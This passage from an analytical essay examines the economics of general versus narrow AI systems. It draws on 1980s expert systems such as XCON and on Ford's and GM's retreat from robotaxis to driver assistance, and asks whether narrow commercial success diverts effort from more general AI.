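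Upkeep also matters, because separate systems each need their own repairs and updates. Suppose each one costs $1 million a year to maintain, while a general system covering all 20 tasks costs $6 million. If the firm builds ten more separate systems, it pays $100 million at the start and $20 million a year afterward. If it moves everything to the general system, including the ten tasks it had already automated, it pays $120 million at the start and $6 million a year afterward. The general system becomes cheaper overall after about 17 months, and after five years it has cost $150 million, compared with $200 million for the separate systems. But if the general system cost $20 million a year to maintain, it would never become cheaper.

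A narrow system can also become obsolete. The financial-data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, mainly from its own financial texts. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), it was more accurate on financial tasks than the general model GPT-3, but GPT-4, a later general model, outperformed it. This is one case from a period of unusually fast progress, but it suggests that a firm with ten narrow systems may eventually have to replace them. When it does, it faces 20 tasks again, and the general system regains its original advantage.

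### Who pays the fixed cost

Most firms never fully face this choice, because they can rent a general model from a supplier. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) describe three costs of such models: a large fixed cost, an additional cost for each version the developer adapts to a customer, and a low running cost. The first two correspond to F and g.

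If 50 firms, each with ten tasks left, split the $100 million fixed cost equally, each would pay $2 million plus $10 million for its adaptations, or $12 million instead of $100 million for separate systems. The supplier will charge more than its costs if it can, but it can make a large profit and still be cheaper. Even a firm with only one task left would save money by renting at cost, paying $3 million instead of $10 million.

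Earlier narrow successes therefore have little effect across the field as a whole. The supplier's case for a general system depends on how many tasks are left across all its possible customers. Narrow products would weaken that case only if they had already taken most of the valuable work nearly everywhere and customers had little reason to replace them.

Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still compete in that market, and each pays the fixed cost. More than one company thinks this is worthwhile, evidently because customers have enough tasks for the models or investors expect that they will.

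### The case for specialists

The rule so far leaves out the cost of using a system once it exists. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) points out that general models need more energy and memory and take longer to answer. It proposes choosing the model M with the highest value of:

P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

P is performance in the field where the customer needs it, E is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, C is its economic cost, and λ is the weight given to that cost. Taken alone, the formula can favor a system that performs too poorly to use. A system that scores 60 at a total cost of 1 beats one that scores 95 at a cost of 10, though a hospital might find only the second acceptable. The proposal works if the customer first sets a minimum standard, and *An Alternative Trajectory* does aim for at least expert-level performance.

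If the general system costs r more than a specialist to run over the life of each task, the threshold becomes F / (s − g − r). For the firm with 20 tasks, the general system stays cheaper as long as r is below $4 million per task. If each use costs one cent more, r reaches that limit at 400 million uses per task. A small specialist model would therefore suit a website that translates billions of sentences, while a legal department with a few thousand questions a year would hardly notice the extra cost of a general system.

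However, developers can train a small model to imitate a large, general one on a particular task, a method called distillation. The customer gets a cheap specialized model, but someone has to build the general model first. Demand for small models can therefore help pay for large ones.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more fundamental argument for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a limited set of tasks will do better than one that spreads its effort over infinitely many, leaving each task a share that shrinks toward zero. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They also argue that competition favors specialists among both animals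 and firms.

This is a good argument against a system that can do literally anything, but no company needs to sell one. The tasks customers pay for have a lot in common, and training on one often helps with another, so a developer doesn't have to divide its effort among them as if they were unrelated. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* describes a trade-off between generality and accuracy at a given level of model complexity. A more complex model can be both more general and more accurate, as GPT-4 was in finance.

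Goldfeder and colleagues would also judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, and faster learning would strengthen the case for shared investment. They suggest that models acquire generic knowledge by learning from unlabeled data. In the rule, generic knowledge is part of F, and fast learning means a low g. If g fell from $5 million to $1 million in the firm's example, the threshold would drop from 20 tasks to about 11. The resulting products would be specialists, but they would still depend on a general investment.

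*Economy of Minds* (2026) offers similarly limited support for narrow roles. It describes a simulated market of AI agents in which a program repeatedly rewrote each agent's prompt (its written instructions) in response to feedback. Agents with narrow roles kept making the same kinds of mistakes, so the program could add concrete rules that prevented them. The generalist's prompt grew longer and more cautious, but the agent became no more competitive and never came to dominate. The experiment is useful evidence about how to organize agents but weak evidence against general models, because it specialized only the agents' instructions and tools.

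### Economies of scope

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Economies of scale make each unit cheaper as a firm produces more of the same product. Vipra and Korinek find large economies of scale in foundation models but only some economies of scope, by which they mean savings for a company that makes several models for different uses.

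A firm can benefit from economies of scope without a general system. A company with one model for law and another for medicine can use the same engineers, computers and sales staff for both. A general model adds to these savings because the two products also share training.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives two reasons why AI agents might lead firms to expand into new industries. First, what an agent learns in one field may help it in another. Second, AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people as a firm grows. Human organizations become harder to run as they get larger, partly because people can pass on only so much of what they know. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement from one agent to all the rest.

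Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. As coordination becomes cheaper and different markets come to value similar capabilities, the model's economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Suppose two firms would gain $5 million by combining but would spend $6 million on coordination. They stay apart until that cost falls below $5 million, and then they merge. If many firms have similar costs, a gradual fall in those costs can lead many of them to merge at about the same time.

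Mergers like these could make general systems more attractive. At the earlier prices, four firms with five tasks each would choose separate systems, since five tasks cost $50 million that way and $105 million with a general system. If the firms merged, they would have 20 tasks, and the general system would save them $80 million.

The model shows only what could happen. Hadfield and Koh also expect AI agents to make shopping easier for consumers by researching products and checking prices. If agents did the same for firms that buy from other firms, specialists should find it easier to survive, by Hanson's reasoning about what firms make and what they buy. If the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of coordinating inside a firm, firms may get smaller. A broad firm could also run thousands of narrow agents without ever building a general one, which would fit Drexler's account.

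### Tools and agents

A general system can still wait for a person to approve everything it does. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems will lose out. A tool, in this sense, works out what to do and shows its answer to a person, whereas an agent works out what to do and then does it. A map app that suggests a route is a tool, and a car that drives the route is an agent.

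Gwern's economic argument is that people slow down the work they share with AI. If a person accounts for a share h of the time and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k) times faster. When the person takes half the time, a machine that does its half ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and the person then accounts for 91% of the remaining time. No machine can make the process more than twice as fast while the person's half stays the same. The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person.

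People can also make the results worse. In chess contests that paired humans with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. Ngo expects similar pressure in business, where a company will have no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out.

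Gwern also argues that a system becomes more intelligent by acting, because it can then choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a part fails, to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures might take a hundred tries or more, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes seven. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that the human games didn't contain.

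This second argument applies more to how developers train a system than to what they sell. A developer can let a system act freely in training, then freeze it and sell it as an adviser, as Drexler's separation of learning from competence allows. DeepMind, for example, could have used the trained AlphaGo only to suggest moves to human players. The economic argument is the stronger reason to expect autonomous products, especially where speed matters or human checks add little.

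One objection is that most software remains passive because buyers want it that way. More autonomy doesn't always serve their aims. Spreadsheets and word processors wait for someone to use them, and no autonomous rival has replaced them. Trading programs do act alone, but within limits, because an owner doesn't want a program that might break the law or gamble the firm's money.

The objection is convincing for work in which people are still deciding what they want. Someone who opens a spreadsheet to plan a budget may change her mind several times, and she would lose the benefit of doing so if an agent handed her a finished budget. The objection is less convincing where the customer wants only the result, such as a paid invoice or a ride home. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

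Gwern's argument is about autonomy, while the fixed-cost rule and economies of scope are about generality, and a system can have one without the other. A trading program can act thousands of times a second and do nothing else, so a firm could meet all the demand for speed with narrow agents. A firm can also spread a chatbot's training cost over hundreds of tasks while a person checks every answer.

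A firm with a narrow AI system may still have to employ people for whatever the system can't handle. Suppose an AI agent deals with refunds, which make up 80% of the calls to a shop's night desk, and the one employee on duty handles complaints and lost parcels. Automating the refunds saves no wages because someone still has to be there, but automating the remaining 20% as well would save the employee's whole salary. The last few tasks can therefore be worth more to automate than all the earlier ones, which gives the firm a reason to want a broader system even though those tasks are also the hardest. A cheaper alternative is to close the desk at night and ask customers with complaints to call in the morning.

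## Expert systems in the 1980s: an early commercial success

Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one kind of problem, were the first narrow AI products profitable enough to draw much of the field toward them. Industry was using several hundred of them by the mid-1980s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985). Some leading researchers came to think this work had drawn AI away from its original goal of human-level intelligence. If they were right, expert systems are an early case of diversion that can be judged with forty years of hindsight.

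### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base contains facts and rules of the form "if this is so, then do that". The inference engine is a program that finds rules whose conditions are met and applies them. Applying one rule changes the facts, which allows other rules to apply, and the program works through the problem in a chain of these steps.

The best-known example was XCON, which checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose their own parts, so almost every order was different. A typical system had about 90 components, chosen from more than 400. Some orders lacked a necessary part, and others combined incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors had to find these problems and work out where everything went. DEC had failed several times to automate this job with ordinary software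 when John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began working on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, translates one of the program's rules into English. Slightly simplified, it reads: if the program is placing circuit boards in a cabinet, the next board connects terminals, enough slots of the right type are free, and the board has no panel space yet, then check whether the panel has room. The program keeps a list of facts about the order and the unfinished design. On each cycle it compares its rules with the list and applies one that fits. If two rules fit, it picks the one that matches the situation in more detail. A stage is finished when none of its rules fit any longer.

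Because of its rules, XCON didn't have to search. An order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each, so a program that tried every combination would face 3^1000 of them, a number with 478 digits. XCON never had to undo a choice, because its rules contained enough knowledge of DEC's products for it to make the right one each time. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind the first expert systems, called this idea the "knowledge principle." According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of US military funding for AI (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the principle holds that a system's success depends on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge it contains.

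### Accuracy and savings

McDermott's first version had 250 rules, took three months of one person's work and could handle simple orders. Five months later the program had 750 rules, because special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In late 1979 six specialists checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten concerned details that the human editors didn't normally work out.

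XCON did worse in everyday use. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although DEC had expected it to get at least 90% right. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which weren't XCON's fault: errors in the input data and complaints from people who were themselves confused. That leaves roughly 24% of orders with a fault in the rules or the parts database. McDermott attributed XCON's performance to the fact that it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. It improved as DEC added rules. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Polit, a DEC employee, calls it dependable and reports that it was configuring every VAX-11 computer, DEC's main line, made in the United States.

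Roland and Shiman report that DEC put the savings from XCON at $40 million a year by the mid-1980s, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million. DEC had some reason to estimate high, because it sold computers to AI laboratories and was interested in selling AI software too. It also had to pay for upkeep, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system. But XCON would have been worthwhile even if the true savings were much smaller. DEC planned a first support group of 12 people, who would have cost $2.4 million a year even at $200,000 each.

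### Why XCON stayed narrow

DEC followed XCON with XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components, and XSITE, which helped prepare a customer's building for a new computer, as well as systems for designing chips and diagnosing faults. The company kept expanding its use of AI by building additional narrow systems. Even XSEL, which passed its orders directly to XCON, needed its own design work at Carnegie Mellon and its own newly trained maintenance staff.

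How much of XCON could be reused depended on how similar the next task was. Two DEC employees extended it to a second VAX model in October 1980, since much of the knowledge was the same. Configuring the company's older PDP-11 computers was in the abstract the same task, but it was harder because they had more than ten times as many components and less definite rules. McDermott thought if he had started with the PDP-11, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

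Only the inference engine could be reused in a different field. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford that diagnosed infections, took 20 person-years to build and had just 475 rules. Its developers removed the medical knowledge and kept the rest as a "shell", which other people could fill with their own rules. But finding the rules was most of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shell takes 30 person-years to develop and cuts the work on each new system from 20 person-years to 18. It makes up for its own development after 15 systems, but after 100 it has saved only 170 person-years out of 2,000. In terms of the fixed-cost rule, adapting the shared system took nearly as much work as starting from scratch. Far more of the original investment carries over to products built on foundation models.

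Upkeep also grew with the number of rules. XCON had 2,500 by the time of Polit's account and, by some estimates, eventually about 6,000. Wright (1993) reports DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of its product knowledge changed every year. If the same share of 6,000 rules changed, the staff would have had to revise about ten or more each working day. Adding rules one at a time also made the rule set convoluted. When McDermott and his colleagues rewrote the program in 1980, they cut it from 750 rules to 500 while adding abilities, but it had grown to 850 by the end of the year. McDermott blamed "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". DEC later designed a new programming language to make the rules easier to change.

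Expert systems were also poor at warning users when a problem lay outside their knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that the rules often didn't specify their own limits. John McCarthy gave an example in his 1984 paper "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense". If MYCIN was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, and the patient would die long before the treatment ended.

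### A paid attempt at generality

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, tried to overcome these limits. In 1983 it announced the Strategic Computing Program, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years. One of the program's aims was what Roland and Shiman call a "generic expert system", a shell that a programmer could load with knowledge of almost any field. DARPA gave first contracts of about $1.8 million to Teknowledge and $1.3 million to IntelliCorp, two young companies with close ties to Feigenbaum.

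Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge's system was late and lacked many of the planned abilities. IntelliCorp's researchers each worked on one part of the problem but never integrated the parts. Both firms went back largely to consulting and building custom systems. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, had already argued that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for particular tasks and not to any general principle of intelligence. He told the companies to expect no further support for this work.

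This episode bears on the diversion claim because the companies had both a commercial reason and a government contract to make their products more general, yet they failed. Contentment with narrow profits therefore can't be the main reason that expert systems stayed narrow.

The market broke down at about the same time. Many AI firms had bought or sold LISP machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), cheaper workstations, especially from Sun Microsystems, destroyed that business, while customers began to doubt how flexible expert systems were. Start-ups couldn't deliver products as fast as their investors expected, and many closed. But expert systems remained in use. A 1997 review put the North American market at about $250 million a year and the number of stand-alone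 systems at more than 12,000.

### Nilsson's and McCarthy's complaints

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that early researchers wanted programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people. In his account, the emphasis then moved to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area. He expected general research to revive and thought general programs would use the specialized ones as tools, as people do.

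Nilsson made the case again ten years later in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), where he proposed to measure progress by how many paid human jobs a machine could do. He argued that researchers should build a general system with a modest set of starting abilities and teach it each job, much as an employer trains a new worker, rather than build a separate special-purpose system for each one.

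McCarthy wrote in the same year that basic researchers should judge their work by how far it advanced human-level AI. He preferred to pursue that goal by expressing common sense in formal logic. In slides on the possible approaches, he conceded that the engineering approach, which studies the problems the world presents, was "presently ahead", but he considered logic the higher goal.

Nilsson and McCarthy were both well placed to see what their colleagues were working on. However, to show that the shift in emphasis to expert systems delayed human-level AI, they would also need to show that the general research people gave up would have made progress.

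### People and money

Some researchers clearly did move to commercial work. Roland and Shiman describe companies luring students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000. Feigenbaum invited 19 other computer scientists, most connected with his Stanford project, to found Teknowledge with him. He also started a master's degree to train people for applied work instead of research. At DEC, several groups competed for the few trained AI specialists. One group had to get its money from other departments, which Polit says favored quick projects over work that could support a wider class of applications.

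Government funding gives a more mixed picture. The National Research Council reports these figures for federal spending on AI research, including the Strategic Computing Program:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $61.5 million | $188 million |
| Basic share of total | 42% | 31% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled in dollars but fell as a share of the total. If basic research had kept its 42% share, it would have received about $114 million in 1988, $28 million more than it did. That is a high estimate of the money diverted from basic research, because it assumes that Congress would have paid just as much for AI with fewer applications in prospect. Time's account suggests that Congress would have paid less, since it credits practical results such as XCON with saving the young AI industry. The National Research Council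 warns that the budget categories are somewhat arbitrary, and basic research included work on specific abilities such as vision as well as on general intelligence.

Political pressure had also begun pushing researchers toward narrow, applied work before anyone made money from expert systems. In 1969, a decade before XCON went into service, Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and in the 1970s DARPA's managers demanded more practical results.

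### Failing methods and scarce computing power

General methods had already run into problems by then. In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first ran their General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problem the way people do. Other researchers wrote programs that could move colored blocks around a table, and hoped to extend these techniques to rail yards and airports. Roland and Shiman explain that the techniques didn't scale, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. In XCON's task, with three options at each step, a computer a million times faster could look only about 13 steps further ahead in the same time. A good general method would skip most of the possibilities, but researchers didn't know how to do that without specialized knowledge.

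Not everyone abandoned the general goal. McCarthy's slides list more than a dozen researchers who had worked since 1958 on putting common sense into logic, and they hadn't reached human-level AI either. Brooks (2018), a roboticist, writes that this goal attracted most researchers to the field during its first sixty years and that they failed to reach it because it is very hard. His point about motives is reasonable evidence that the field never lacked people who wanted to work on general intelligence. It doesn't refute Nilsson, though, since a person can enter AI hoping to build a mind and then spend a career on programs that diagnose faulty machines.

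Scarce computing power explains the delay even better, at least for systems that learn from data. According to the National Research Council, James and Janet Baker developed a speech-recognition program at IBM in the late 1970s that relied on statistics, such as how likely one word is to follow another. It took about an hour to decode one sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 1997 their own company began selling a program that took continuous dictation on a personal computer, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The Bakers had started that product after realizing that desktop computers would soon be fast enough.

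Today's general models also learn from data, but they need vastly more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The Strategic Computing Program's goal for 1992 was a computer capable of a billion operations a second, which would have needed about ten million years to do the same training. Another $28 million a year for basic research would hardly have narrowed that gap. It might have produced better learning methods sooner, or a general approach that needed much less computation, so diversion may have caused some delay. But McCarthy, for one, would have spent the money on logic, and developers eventually built general models with a different approach.

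The end of the boom also did little for general research. If expert systems had been holding back that research mainly by taking its money and staff, it should have gained when the market collapsed. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, left for a research post at Stanford in 1987 for more stable funding. But DARPA's annual information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

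## Ford and General Motors: robotaxis dropped for driver assistance

Ford and General Motors each spent years and billions of dollars developing driverless cars, then turned to systems that help a human driver. Unlike the developers of expert systems, who tried and failed to make their products more general, the two carmakers gave up autonomy more than generality, since a robotaxi only drives. Even so, if profits from limited AI persuade firms to stop pursuing more ambitious systems, the effect should be visible at these two companies, because both had a limited product to fall back on.

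### Ford closes Argo AI

In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel, for ride-hailing services by 2021. The next year it committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up whose founders had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber. Volkswagen later became an equal partner. By 2022 Argo was testing cars without a human driver in Miami and Austin, but it was far from profitable.

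Ford pulled out of Argo in October 2022, and Argo closed. Ford took a $2.7 billion charge on its investment, which left it with a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. The company said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and that Ford would move its own spending from level 4 systems, which need no human backup, to level 2 and level 3 systems developed in house. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself.

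Farley's claim that Ford might not have to create the technology itself matters more here than his claim that profit was a long way off. A company may keep funding research that is far from profitable, as drug companies do. But if Ford could buy a finished system later, it could leave other companies to pay for the failed attempts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developing a driverless system costs $10 billion and has an even chance of success, and that a supplier will eventually sell one for $2,000 per car. A carmaker that wants 500,000 a year would pay the supplier $1 billion a year. Developing its own system has an even chance of saving that money, so the expected saving is $500 million a year, and recovering the $10 billion would take 20 years even without interest. If the supplier charged $6,000, it would take less than seven years. Waiting therefore makes sense if several suppliers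 are likely to compete, but it is risky if one company might control the technology or refuse to sell it.

### General Motors gives up Cruise's taxis

GM bought Cruise in 2016 in a deal valued at roughly $1 billion (Shontell, 2026, *GM's Mary Barra says the EV transition is still the destination*). Cruise got further than Argo. It carried paying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

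In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, having spent about $10 billion on the company. It planned to buy out Cruise's remaining shareholders, combine Cruise's engineers with its own and work on driver assistance, which GM described as "on a path to fully autonomous personal vehicles". It expected the restructuring to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, explained the decision more fully in Fortune's *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026). She said that Cruise had been "a generation behind on technology" and would have needed a lot more time and money to catch up. She added that GM runs no bus or taxi fleets, so even a working robotaxi would have taken it into an unfamiliar business. Neither reason was that GM was satisfied with Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system.

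### The accident and the money

Cruise had been in serious trouble for more than a year when GM made its announcement, which didn't mention this. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise denied withholding it.

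Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to correct their software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal road-safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

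These penalties were tiny compared with Cruise's loss of about $2.7 billion in 2023. The lost time and trust did more damage, because Cruise had to stop carrying passengers while its competitors continued. But the accident can't fully explain GM's decision to drop robotaxis. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, eight months after the accident, and in August Cruise agreed to offer rides through Uber the following year. Ford had also given up on robotaxis, without any comparable accident. The accident probably made an expensive project slower and even more expensive, at a company that already had doubts about paying for it.

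Scaling costs would have been a problem in any case. The hypothetical robotaxi described earlier brings in $30,000 a year more than it costs to run. GM would need more than 33,000 of them to cover $1 billion a year in development spending, and buying them at $100,000 each would cost $3.3 billion. At the same rate, the 950 vehicles that Cruise recalled would have earned less than $30 million a year after running costs. With driver assistance, customers buy the cars, so GM needs no fleet of its own.

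GM could have afforded to keep funding robotaxis. Its automotive business has generated more than $10 billion a year in adjusted free cash flow since 2022, according to Statementdog's *通用汽車 (GM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July 2026 earnings call. GM has used much of its spare cash to buy back shares, and GM (2026) announced in October that its board had approved another $20 billion of purchases. The pressure on capital came from more attractive uses for the money, and Barra told Fortune that she and her colleagues were "stewards of our shareholders' capital". Ford's position was a little different because Argo had failed to find new investors, so Ford and Volkswagen would have had to pay for everything.

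Robotaxis might also have reduced both companies' car sales. This replacement effect would have given them a reason to hold back, but neither company cited it.

### Was driver assistance already profitable?

Ford had been selling BlueCruise, its hands-free highway system, for little more than a year when it closed Argo. BlueCruise initially cost $600 for three years, or $200 a year. Ford was choosing it for the money it expected the product to make, since even 100,000 customers at that price would have brought in only $20 million a year, less than 1% of the charge Ford took on Argo.

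Super Cruise was better established by December 2024. GM offered it on more than 20 models, and drivers were using it for over 10 million miles a month. But the business was still small. According to GM's *Q4 2025 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), subscribers grew by nearly 80% in 2025 to more than 620,000, which implies about 350,000 at the end of 2024. If all of those 350,000 had paid the current price of $39.99 a month, revenue would have been about $170 million a year. GM expected more than $200 million in Super Cruise revenue for 2025, according to Interactive Brokers.

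GM expected to save at least $1 billion a year by ending the taxi project, about five times the revenue it expected from Super Cruise the following year. The saving would have justified the decision even if GM had sold no driver assistance. Super Cruise gave the company a use for Cruise's engineers and a way to present the change as progress, but its profits can't have been the main reason for leaving robotaxis.

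This weakens the idea that a comfortable narrow business made GM stop. The prospect of selling driver assistance may still have made it easier to give up robotaxis. Without that product, GM would have had to choose between continuing with Cruise and leaving automated driving to others, and some companies in that position might have continued.

### How Super Cruise has done since

Super Cruise revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 60% higher than a year earlier, and GM was on track to reach its target of about $400 million for the year, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving*, which cites the company's results presentation. The target is plausible but ambitious, because growth of 60% for the whole year would turn $200 million into only $320 million. To reach $400 million, GM would need to have earned about $250 million in 2025 or grown faster in other quarters.

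These figures are easy to confuse with those for OnStar, GM's wider business in connected services such as emergency calls. OnStar's digital revenue, which includes Super Cruise, should exceed $3 billion in 2026, so Super Cruise accounts for roughly an eighth of it. In the July call, GM's chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, also gave a figure of $400 million for the year's growth in all of OnStar's digital revenue.

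GM keeps about 70 cents of every dollar of software and services revenue, according to Carscoops' *GM Keeps 70 Cents Of Every Subscription Dollar*, which relies on a report by Business Insider. At that margin, $400 million in Super Cruise revenue would leave $280 million, about 2% of the roughly $15 billion operating profit GM forecasts for 2026. Super Cruise's margin could easily be below the average because OnStar is a much older service, and the 70% figure probably leaves out much of the cost of developing the next version. So Super Cruise clearly brings in more than it costs to provide, but it is uncertain whether it makes an operating profit.

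GM's subscriber numbers also overstate how many people have decided to pay, because the first three years of Super Cruise come with the car. GM spreads part of the car's price over those years as Super Cruise revenue. It expects 850,000 subscribers by the end of 2026. Revenue of $400 million is about $540 per subscriber, based on the average number during the year, but a year's subscription costs $480. Much of the revenue must therefore come from the price of new cars.

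A better test of demand comes when the three years end. Jacobson reported that 30% to 40% of customers sign up, apparently meaning drivers whose included period has run out. That is a good result for a monthly charge on a car, but most drivers still let the service lapse. More use it while it is included, with nearly 70% of customers turning it on at least once a month, according to 智通财经's *通用汽车(GM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of GM's October earnings call. Few cars have finished their three years so far. Jacobson explained that those now doing so date from the end of the chip shortage, when GM could fit Super Cruise to fewer vehicles.

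Even so, GM has good reason to expect growth. It is making Super Cruise standard on the most expensive versions of its new Chevrolet and GMC pickups and optional on most others, and it expects this to add 160,000 equipped vehicles. Barra told investors in October that the number of vehicles with Super Cruise would reach a million and could grow by almost half in 2027. Joe Spak, an analyst at UBS, said on the July call that Super Cruise came in a package costing $6,000 to $7,000 on one pickup and seemed to cost at least $4,000 on other vehicles. Driver assistance can therefore earn GM money by helping it sell higher-priced trucks, and little of that money is counted as Super Cruise revenue.

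### The next step: eyes off the road

GM is preparing an eyes-off version of its system rather than just adding roads and models to the current one. The new version will come first to the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. In October 2026, GM said it had begun testing pre-production vehicles on a track, EconoTimes reports. It didn't say which gasoline SUVs and pickups would get the feature afterward, or when. The Cadillac could get it "as early as 2028", and the feature will work only on supported roads, in suitable conditions and where state rules allow it.

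Barra told Shontell that this would be "the start of then getting to full autonomy". She also said she was done making predictions, having once expected GM's self-driving cars to be on the road in 2019. Her record is a reason to treat 2028 as a plan rather than a forecast, but GM's track tests and the new computing platform it is developing for its cars suggest that it is spending substantial money on the effort.

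Ford announced a similar plan in January 2026, to offer eyes-off driving in 2028 on its new platform for lower-priced electric vehicles. Ford is designing much of the hardware and software itself, which it expects to make the system affordable on cheaper cars. It had already brought about 550 former Argo employees into Latitude AI, a subsidiary it set up in 2023 to develop driver assistance. Ford hasn't announced a return to robotaxis.

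Eyes-off driving is much harder than hands-free driving, even on the same highway. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and customers use it for a million miles a day. If drivers are paying attention, those 100 daily mistakes give engineers useful examples and may cause few crashes. If drivers are watching films, each mistake is an emergency. The company has to make such mistakes far rarer, or have the car recognize trouble early enough to hand over control or stop safely. Driver assistance provides data and income that help with this, but a company can sell it for years without solving the problem.

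### Stopped, slowed down or left to others?

Both companies stopped developing robotaxis, and neither has replaced them with another car that can cross a city without a human driver. Their plans for private cars are less ambitious because they involve highway driving, with no pedestrians and few intersections. But both companies kept working on autonomy. Ford named level 3 as a goal on the day it closed Argo, and GM called driver assistance a path to full autonomy on the day it gave up robotaxis. Companies say such things to soften bad news, but both have since announced products consistent with those statements.

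The change therefore looks more like a slower route to the same goal, especially for GM. Robotaxi companies start with highly automated cars in a small area and then expand it, while GM started with driver assistance on hundreds of thousands of miles of road and is now trying to automate more of the driving. Barra told Fortune that much of Cruise's technology carried over and that many of Cruise's staff are working on autonomous private cars. She also pointed out that robotaxis don't work everywhere either, so both routes depend on gradually expanding the conditions in which a car can drive itself.

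The two routes may not lead to the same result, however. Barra herself said that robotaxis and autonomous private cars differ significantly. A taxi company can limit its cars to streets that it has mapped in detail and send staff when one gets stuck. The maker of a private car has to keep the price of sensors down and can't count on the owner to clean them. If eyes-off highway driving sells well, GM may also find that each further step, such as city streets, costs more than customers will pay, and stop there, at a higher level of automation than it has reached so far.

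Farley's remark about not having to create the technology supports the third reading, in which the carmakers left the work to suppliers and rivals. Volkswagen is the clearest example. When it stopped funding Argo, it continued its driverless van project with Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems. Ford and GM have followed this course only in part. Both rely on other companies to develop robotaxis, which they may never buy, but Ford is developing its own eyes-off system for drivers. GM buys chips for automated driving from Nvidia but wants to lead in autonomous private cars.

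If Ford and General Motors simply stopped developing robotaxis, the field lost two of its best-funded American developers. The loss would be smaller than the drop in funding suggests, because people moved to new companies. Argo's founders started Stack AV, which develops driverless trucks, and Kyle Vogt, who had led Cruise, started a company that makes household robots. Some of the lost work also duplicated what other companies were doing. Cruise's system was a generation behind, so its spending probably contributed less to the field than the same amount spent by the leader.

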